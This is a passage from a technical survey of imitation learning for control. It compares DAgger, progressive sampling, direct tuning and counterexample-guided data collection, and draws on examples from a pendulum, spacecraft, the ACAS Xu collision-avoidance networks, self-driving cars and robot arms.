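| Uniform starts | 2.15 | 1.89 |
| Starts where the learner's total cost is high | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Starts where the expert acts strongly | 1.75 | 1.44 |
| Starts where a network predicts the cost badly | 1.45 | 1.24 |
| Learner's states at 10 and 14 seconds | 1.17 | 1.06 |

Tripling the number of uniform starts helped a great deal, and choosing the starts carefully helped further. But no choice of starting states gave the network the training data it needed for the late part of the flight.

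In the second problem, a seven-jointed arm has to reach a target posture in 0.8 seconds. Training from more starting points hardly helped. Networks trained on 300 and 900 optimal paths had mean ratios of 1.92 and 1.89. The ratio for each test was capped at 2, so these networks failed almost every test. Two rounds of re-collection lowered the mean to between 1.07 and 1.15, depending on the chosen times.

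Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with a version of DAgger that flies the first network all the way to the last chosen time, computes optimal paths from its states at every chosen time, and retrains once. On the original problems the two methods did about equally well. The gap opened when they cut the data or lengthened the arm's movement:

| Mean cost ratio | Landing, 500 starts | Landing, 300 starts | Short reach | Long reach |
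|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive sampling | 1.09 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 1.36 |
| DAgger, one round | 1.07 | 1.41 | 1.05 | 1.85 |

On the long reach, a second round of DAgger raised its ratio to 1.93. Taking the last sample at 0.48 seconds instead of 0.64 lowered it to 1.63. Both results fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation that a poor first network goes so far off course late in the movement that it reaches states a good controller would never visit, and that labels for those states can mislead training. The progressive method visits late states only with a network that already handles the early ones. But its results on the long reach varied a lot across five training runs, with an average ratio of 1.36 and a best of 1.02.

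Errors can also build up in another way, as the simple continuous-time system x' = u shows. Suppose the solver's action is off by the same small random amount along a whole path. After 30 seconds, the error has moved the state 30 times as far as after one second. With 3,000 solutions and a small systematic bias, the formulas of Zhang and colleagues give an extra cost of 0.093 for plain training, at least 0.024 for their version of DAgger, and at most 0.0006 for progressive sampling every second. DAgger does worse than progressive sampling here because it keeps the late parts of old paths, where the most error has accumulated. Using only the first action of every solution would avoid this problem but require many more solutions.

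These experiments ran one or two rounds of data collection with an expert whose labels are hard to obtain. Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds with labels that were easy to obtain, and later rounds can outweigh bad early data, so the experiments here don't show that DAgger fails in its usual form.

### Tuning the controller through the simulation

An engineer who can simulate the system has an alternative to asking the expert for more labels. In *Closing the gap*, Origer and Izzo (2024) cloned optimal controllers for a 4.6-year orbital transfer and a 38-minute landing on the asteroid Psyche. They trained on trajectories generated backwards from the target, then tried two ways of reducing the remaining error.

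For DAgger, they had the network fly the spacecraft, computed optimal trajectories from states along its path, and kept the states where the network's action was wrong by more than a threshold. For direct tuning, they simulated a whole flight and measured how far the spacecraft ended from its target. They then calculated how each of the network's weights affected that distance, adjusted the weights to reduce it, and repeated. Direct tuning uses no expert actions, only the starting states and optimal flight times. The table shows how much each method reduced the average miss over 500 trajectories.

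| | DAgger | Direct tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, position | 14% | 70% |
| Transfer, velocity | 28% | 70% |
| Landing, position | 22% | 98% |
| Landing, velocity | 15% | 40% |

The comparison favours direct tuning because direct tuning minimises the same error that was measured, the miss at the optimal arrival time. DAgger minimises the error in the actions, which also affects fuel use, but Origer and Izzo compared only final position and velocity. Still, missing the target is a serious fault in a spacecraft, and matching the expert's actions more closely did little to reduce the miss.

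The solver that served as DAgger's expert sometimes returned only locally optimal trajectories, which put inferior actions into the training data. For the landing, the solver took a long time to converge from some of the network's states and sometimes never did. Training on the new examples could also make the network perform worse on the old ones, so Origer and Izzo counted the loss on the new examples a tenth as much. Direct tuning did not cause this problem in their experiments, but it has to track the effect of every network weight through the whole flight, so it suits only small networks.

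### Querying the expert where progress stalls

De Baecke and colleagues trained a Furuta pendulum controller on both evenly spaced states and states from the learner's own runs. They first trained the network on a grid-based set of 15,601 points. They then repeated a cycle of running, querying and retraining 1,441 times, which added 1,189,320 points, so the initial set is 1.3% of the total. A filter that keeps the dataset optimally sampled removed about 40% of the added points as redundant.

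De Baecke and colleagues collect labels only where the learner seems to lose time, whereas DAgger would collect them regardless of how well the learner already handles a state. Their MPC minimizes the time to reach the upright position, so every solution also gives the *time-to-go*, the time left until the pendulum arrives. A second output of the network predicts this time. With a good controller, the prediction should fall by 0.03 seconds at every 0.03-second step.

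Suppose the predictions during a run are 1.20, 1.17, 1.14, 1.38 and 1.35. The fourth should have been 1.11, so the action before it seems to have delayed the pendulum by 0.27 seconds. The algorithm flags the jump and samples states around it, including earlier ones, for the expert to label, since the harmful action may have come before the jump. It favours states early in a run, where errors have more time to spread, and runs whose predictions differ most from a steady countdown. It allows for brief irregularities because the predictions are noisy.

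The network's only input is the current state, so it can't produce a steady countdown by subtracting 0.03 from its previous prediction. A long, steady countdown therefore suggests that both its predictions and its actions are right. This is an advantage over measures of the network's uncertainty, which can be low even when the network is wrong. The countdown also separates harmless errors from harmful ones, because it hardly changes if the next step corrects an error. However, De Baecke and colleagues don't prove that a bad controller can never produce a steady countdown, and the check can only find faults on runs that someone has tried.

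One experiment tested the selection rule by replacing it with DAgger and with a rule that queries the expert where the network is uncertain, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. The original rule reached a comparable failure rate in about a third of DAgger's training time and with less than half the data. The experiment used only one system. It also included no training run without the initial grid of evenly spaced states, so it doesn't show how much that grid contributed.

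In a test from 1,000 random starting states, the network reached the target in time from 95.7% of them, and the MPC from 95.8%. The network succeeded from all 42 states where the MPC failed, so the solver, not physical limits, caused those failures. The network's median time was longer, at 1.62 seconds compared with 1.35, but it was faster than the MPC from some states.

On the real pendulum, the network ran 250 times a second on a laptop. It swung the rod up and balanced it, and the motion closely matched the simulation in one main run and four repeats. Near the upright position, the motor command oscillated rapidly, but the rod stayed up. De Baecke and colleagues attributed the oscillation to sensor noise and differences between the model and the machine. The 1,000 varied starts were all in simulation, so the hardware result shows that the controller transfers to a real machine but not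 how it copes with unusual starts on one.

### Searching for failures on a grid

Runs from random starting states may miss rare failures, so *counterexample-guided collection* searches for failures deliberately. The engineer writes the requirement as a formula that a computer can check, for example that the pendulum never swings past a certain angle and settles within three seconds. An optimiser then searches for a starting state that leads to a *counterexample*, a run in which the learner breaks the requirement.

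A method from 2024 combines this search with a grid that measures coverage. It divides the state space into equal cells with sides of length 2δ, so that every state is within δ of the centre of its cell in each coordinate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the expert from evenly spaced starting states, keep at most one recorded state per cell, and train the learner.
2. Search for counterexamples.
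3. From the failed runs, take states in cells that have no data yet, preferably cells next to covered ones, and run the expert from there.
4. Add the new states, again at most one per cell, and retrain.

Unlike in uniform sampling, the grid does not have to be filled here. Dividing each of the Furuta pendulum's four state variables into 20 intervals gives 160,000 cells, most of which can stay empty if no failure leads to them. The one-per-cell rule also keeps states around the target from dominating the data.

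The procedure can end before it runs out of rounds if the search finds no counterexample. This is good evidence that the learner meets the requirement, but not proof, since the optimiser may have missed one. The procedure can also end early if the search finds counterexamples that pass only through covered cells, in which case the grid is probably too coarse. This is likely to happen where the expert's action changes sharply within a cell, because one example can't show the change.

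The learner doesn't have to copy the expert closely to pass. A learner that takes a different route and settles faster produces no counterexample and triggers no new queries. STRIDE, a method that De Baecke and colleagues criticise, chooses states by the distance between the learner's trajectory and the expert's, so it would trigger new queries in that case. It could also miss a failure that starts close to the expert's path.

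### Expert queries, unsafe runs and states with no good answer

DAgger's labels can take a lot of computation even when the expert is a program. De Baecke and colleagues added 1,189,320 points, which came from 19,822 solutions of 60 steps each. At the MPC's average of 114 milliseconds per solution, these would take about 38 minutes, so much of the training time probably went into the 1,441 rounds of retraining. With other experts, querying takes most of the time. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), learners trained with DAgger always made lower-cost decisions than those trained only on recorded data. But training took more than twice as long with one kind of expert, and with another, which had full information, every new state required solving another optimisation problem. The benefit also levelled off, probably because the data already covered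 the relevant states.

Several methods query the expert about only some of the visited states. ThriftyDAgger, as *Physical AI* describes it, queries the expert in states where several networks disagree or where the task seems likely to fail. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) queries the expert only about states far from the existing data, in one batch after each run. Batching suits a slow expert, but distance is a poor way to choose queries where the expert's action changes sharply between neighbouring states.

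The learner also has to control the system before it is well trained, which is harmless in simulation but can break a real machine. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), a network trained on only the first recordings steered to cut corners on its way to the racing line. A *safety filter*, which overrides actions that could lead to a collision, kept the car on the track while the network collected its data. An MPC then labelled the states offline. Its planning horizon was too long to use in real time, so the network could learn from a better expert than any that could have driven the car.

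*TubeDAgger* (2025) calculates which states the system could reach to decide when the expert must step in. Ross and colleagues let the expert take over at random steps, with a probability that shrinks each round. This helped slightly in the Mario game because it freed Mario from places where he would otherwise have been stuck for most of the run. But every intervention changes which states the learner visits. Even if the expert has only a 1% chance of taking over at each step, it acts at least once in 63% of 100-step runs. A safety filter also changes which states the learner visits, so a network trained with one should keep using it after training.

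An MPC can't provide useful labels outside its feasible set, and near the edge its solver may fail or return a poor plan. An expert can also have information that the learner lacks. In the work of Boyalakuntla and colleagues, the expert observes objects hidden behind the robot's arm, so two situations that look the same to the learner may need different pushes. More labels won't remove the resulting error. To reduce it, Boyalakuntla and colleagues gave the learner a memory of earlier observations and a predicted course of events.

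No expert can save a pendulum whose arm is moving too fast to stop before its limit, so the mistake that put it there leads to a large loss whatever the learner does next. The linear bound then loses its advantage. Labels can help on states a few steps earlier, when the arm can still stop, and a rule that also queries states before the first sign of trouble may find them.

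## Evidence from robots, aircraft and vehicles

Most of the comparisons so far took place in simulation, where an engineer can start the system in any state and a crash does no damage. Work on real aircraft, cars and robot arms shows which training states engineers can get without these advantages. It also tests controllers under conditions that simulations often leave out, such as changing light and other road users. But this work rarely includes a controlled comparison. Teams usually pick one source of states and adjust the network, labels and sensors along the way, so a success or failure has several possible causes.

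### A collision-avoidance table copied in full

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its state has seven numbers, which describe the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same altitude, and the previous advisory.

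In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a network to replace the expert, a table that scores each advisory in every state of a grid. Even a reduced version of the table has 120 million states and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. Training on the whole grid was the obvious choice because the table already held the expert's scores for every state. The grid isn't strictly uniform, since its designers had removed states, mainly where the scores change slowly.

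The network needed only 2.4 megabytes and gave the wrong advisory in 2.02% of the grid states, or about 2.4 million. States that call for a turn were harder to learn, and with an ordinary squared loss the network matched the table in only 72–74% of them. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% with a loss that penalizes errors more heavily when they could change which advisory scores highest.

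In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had a lower risk of a near mid-air collision than the table it had copied, 1.27 per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.55. Julian and colleagues' explanation is that the table rounds each state to the nearest grid point, while the network varies smoothly between them. But the network took 50 times as long to run, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, each covering one part of the grid. They then compared these with an updated table:

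| | Near collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1,472 | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1,846 | 4.8% |
| After removing a jump from the scores | 1,564 | 4.4% |
| After also training for later score adjustments | 1,451 | 3.1% |

The first set of networks was less safe than the table, even though its training data covered the whole grid. One cause was a penalty that made the score for "clear of conflict" jump abruptly between neighbouring states. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and used a formula to add it back to the network's output. They also changed the loss to account for adjustments that the system makes to the scores before choosing an advisory. Both improvements changed what the networks had to learn but kept the same training states.

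### What verification found

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined the 45 networks with a solver that can prove statements about every input in a range, including those between grid points. Of ten desired properties, seven held wherever the solver finished. For example, the networks it checked never gave "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. One check timed out, and another property failed in 35 networks in a way the researchers later judged acceptable. The last property failed because of a real fault in one network, which contradicted the table when the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn.

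These properties concern single advisories. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied aircraft following one advisory after another. They worked backwards from collisions to find the earlier states that lead to them. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight, they usually found a near collision within a minute of computation.

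In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped from −180 to 180 degrees. Those two values describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Random testing would easily miss such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per 1.5 million random encounters when both aircraft flew at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the altitude difference was changing. They did prove the system safe for fast aircraft (1,000 to 1,200 feet per second) if it rounds each state to a grid before using the networks.

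Full coverage of the grid evidently did not make the networks safe. But Bak and Tran's analysis doesn't separate the networks' errors from faults in the table, which may have caused some of the collisions. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) found that several properties Katz and colleagues had proved for some networks do not hold for the tables.

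Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the public networks with the tables. The networks matched the table's advice in 92–99% of the states where it was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those that need a turn. Some of the mismatch may arise because the networks were trained to copy different tables, since the five tables together hold about 449 million states, almost four times as many as the grid that Julian and colleagues describe. A network that always gave "clear of conflict" would have a low overall error rate wherever such states dominate, so that rate is a poor measure of accuracy in the states that matter most.

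### Correcting the copy, or doing without it

If the expert's answers fit in a table, engineers can check the network at every grid point and correct each error. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) stored the network with a small table of the states it gets wrong. They tested this on two simplified collision-avoidance systems with about 2 million and 36 million grid states. In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the data and the small table supplied the rest.

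Christensen and colleagues trained and tested on the same complete set of grid states. In most imitation learning this would hide overfitting, but here the goal is to memorise the set, since it contains every grid state. The resulting guarantee holds only at the grid points, so a system would have to round each measured state to the nearest grid point for the guarantee to apply.

Boniol and colleagues used no learning and instead converted each table into a *binary decision diagram*, a graph of yes-or-no questions that merges repeated parts. The diagrams give exactly the same advisories as the tables and take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each, instead of 944. But they don't keep the scores, which the system needs to combine threats from several aircraft.

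In a status report, the FAA (2026), the US aviation regulator, lists the 2020 standard for ACAS Xu under an equipment order signed on 26 February 2026. Boniol and colleagues describe the operational system as relying on certified tables, so the order isn't evidence that the neural networks are in use. None of these studies included a second set of networks trained on states from simulated flights, so they don't show how much training on the full grid helped.

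### Off-centre views of the road

According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), imitation learning for cars began with ALVINN, a small network that steered a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images because real ones were hard to collect. A simulator can also show the road from the wrong part of the lane, where a careful driver seldom goes.

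Pomerleau later trained ALVINN on real images while a person drove. The recordings lacked mistakes, so he altered the images to make the vehicle seem off-centre and used geometry to work out the steering label that would bring it back. Suppose a car is 1 metre to the left of its lane's centre, parallel to the road, and should reach the centre after 20 metres. It has to follow an arc with a radius of about 20²/(2 · 1) = 200 metres. The engineer chooses the 20 metres, so the learner copies the engineer's idea of a good recovery rather than the driver's.

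Shifted views don't help with situations that the drive never included. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, notes that a typical four-minute training drive includes few or no passing cars, and that meeting one later could make the network drive erratically. Pomerleau modelled how such rare scenes look and added them to the training data. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour, but a single successful drive can't show how far it would have got without the added scenes.

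Later systems shift the path as well as the view. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ChauffeurNet as training on paths that deviate from the recorded one, including artificial collisions and trips off the road. SimScale also deviates from the recorded path, and it renders what the car's cameras would have seen from the new position. Rendering matters because shifting a photograph works for a flat road but not for a parked van, whose hidden side the camera never recorded.

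### How much the added paths help

Li and colleagues measured the effect of displaced paths on one part of a driving system. Their planner proposes several paths for the next four seconds, and a separate network, the *scorer*, picks one. Good planners propose mostly safe paths, so the scorer gets few examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Li and colleagues therefore shifted the human's path in small steps towards the edge of the road or towards the car in front. Each series of shifted paths has one near miss and three violations. For the car in front, the gaps are 0.5, −0.2, −0.6 and −1.0 metres, where a negative gap means contact. A simulator then labels each path, so the method needs no further input from the human driver.

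The table shows scores on a benchmark of recorded scenes, where 100 is perfect and any scene with a collision scores zero. Results with a scorer are averages over three training runs.

| | DiffusionDrive planner | MeanFuser planner |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 88.1 | 89.0 |
| With a scorer trained on the planner's own proposals | 89.3 | 89.7 |
| With displaced paths added to the scorer's training | 89.5 | 89.9 |

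On a newer version of the benchmark, the displaced paths added 0.4 and 0.3 points. The comparison isolates their effect unusually well because the planner stayed the same and only the scorer's training paths changed. The gain is small, though, and provides little evidence about recovery. Every displaced path begins at the human's actual position, with the camera images from that position, and branches off only later. The car also commits to one four-second path per scene, so the test never puts it in a state caused by its own earlier mistakes.

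*DriveMLP* (2026) does train the learner in states it reaches itself. The recording contains no human action for those states, so the method rewards the learner for staying near the human's position at the same moment. Leaving out a tiny constant, the reward is

exp(−α · δ/κ),

where δ is the distance between the two cars, κ is how far the human moved in the last step, and α sets the strictness. With α = 1, being 1 metre away earns 0.72 if the human moved 3 metres in that step, but only 0.14 if the human moved half a metre. Training stops a run when the car gets too far from the human's path. Beyond that point the recorded traffic no longer behaves as real traffic would, because the other drivers were reacting to a car somewhere else. A recording therefore limits how far off course the learner can usefully practise.

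*Beyond Planning* (2026) deals with the missing actions by training mainly on where the car should go. Even on the human's path, the recorded commands are poor labels because they were stored less often than the controller acts. On recovery examples, the method ignores the recorded pedal commands, presumably because they were recorded while the car was on course.

### A recovery without recovery data

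A car trained on displaced states may recover from a mistake for reasons other than that training. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reports observations of a controller leaving its lane or the road in the driving simulator CARLA, steering back and continuing along its route. The project's recovery recordings can't explain this, because they date from 17 May 2026, a week after the released controller. The only off-centre examples in the controller's training data were starting positions shifted by up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees, far less than the deviations it recovered from.

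The author does not claim a cause but proposes a test. The car starts at a set distance and angle from the lane. It passes if, within five seconds and without a collision, it gets within half a metre and 5 degrees of the lane's centre line and stays there for a second. Running this test on two controllers, one trained with the recovery recordings and one without, would measure what the recordings add.

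### Robot arms and human demonstrators

A uniform sample of camera images would be useless for training a robot arm because nearly all of them would look like static. One version of ALVINN used an image of 30 × 32 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁹⁶⁰, or about 10²⁸⁹, possible images. Sampling scenes makes more sense, but someone has to set up each one by hand. If ten features, such as an object's position and the lighting, had three settings each, there would be 59,049 combinations. Arranging them all at a minute each would take 41 days without a break.

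People are also poor at choosing actions for isolated states. Someone looking at a photograph of a half-closed gripper can't say how far each joint should move in the next thirtieth of a second, and the photograph may not show how heavy or slippery the object is. People demonstrate whole movements, so their data, like any expert trajectories, contain correlated states and lack failures.

*Physical AI* points out that letting the learner make its own mistakes in real attempts also takes up equipment and often requires a person to supervise the robot and reset the scene. A failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot somewhere from which it can't continue its original plan.

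Engineers can still vary the rooms, objects and starting positions between demonstrations. It is hard to tell how much this variety helps, because larger datasets are usually also more varied. Cowling's larger sets of demonstrations, for instance, probably also showed the ball in new places. Xu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of variety, since their guided and ordinary sets were about the same size. However, the guidance changed the camera views, hand positions and starting points together.

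Neither study separates the effect of new rooms from that of new objects. A direct test would train one controller on, say, 400 demonstrations from one room and another on 10 demonstrations from each of 40 rooms, then try both in rooms outside both training sets. Repeating the test with one object and with 40 would show whether new objects help as much as new rooms.

### Which states engineers can get

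| | State | Expert | Cost of a failure in use | Training states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7 numbers | a table with every answer | a mid-air collision | the whole grid |
| Road driving | camera images and the car's motion | a person, usually in a recording | a crash | the driver's path and displaced copies |
| Robot arm | camera images and joint positions | a person guiding the arm | a broken object or a manual reset | demonstrations in varied scenes |

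Uniform coverage is possible when the state has few dimensions and the expert can supply an action for any state. The Furuta pendulum also meets both conditions, since four numbers describe its state and the expert is an MPC. Because of this, and because a fall does little harm, De Baecke and colleagues could combine a grid with states from the learner's own runs before moving to hardware.

The size of the state and the type of expert usually change together, which makes it hard to tell which matters more. *Deep AutoRally* offers a partial comparison on a real scaled-down rally car. Collecting the learner's own states with DAgger improved driving on tasks with a clear objective when the expert was an MPC. For complex tasks with a human expert, such as avoiding obstacles from raw camera images, the researchers preferred to record all the data in advance. But the task changed along with the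 expert, so the difficulty of querying a person may be only part of the reason for that preference.

The more serious a failure would be, the more an engineer wants training data from the states just before it, and the more dangerous those states are to collect. ACAS Xu's designers avoided this conflict by computing the collision states instead of flying into them. Engineers working on self-driving cars can edit a recording to put the car closer to the kerb. Engineers training robot arms have fewer such shortcuts, since moving the gripper a centimetre in a recorded image doesn't show whether a cup would have slipped.
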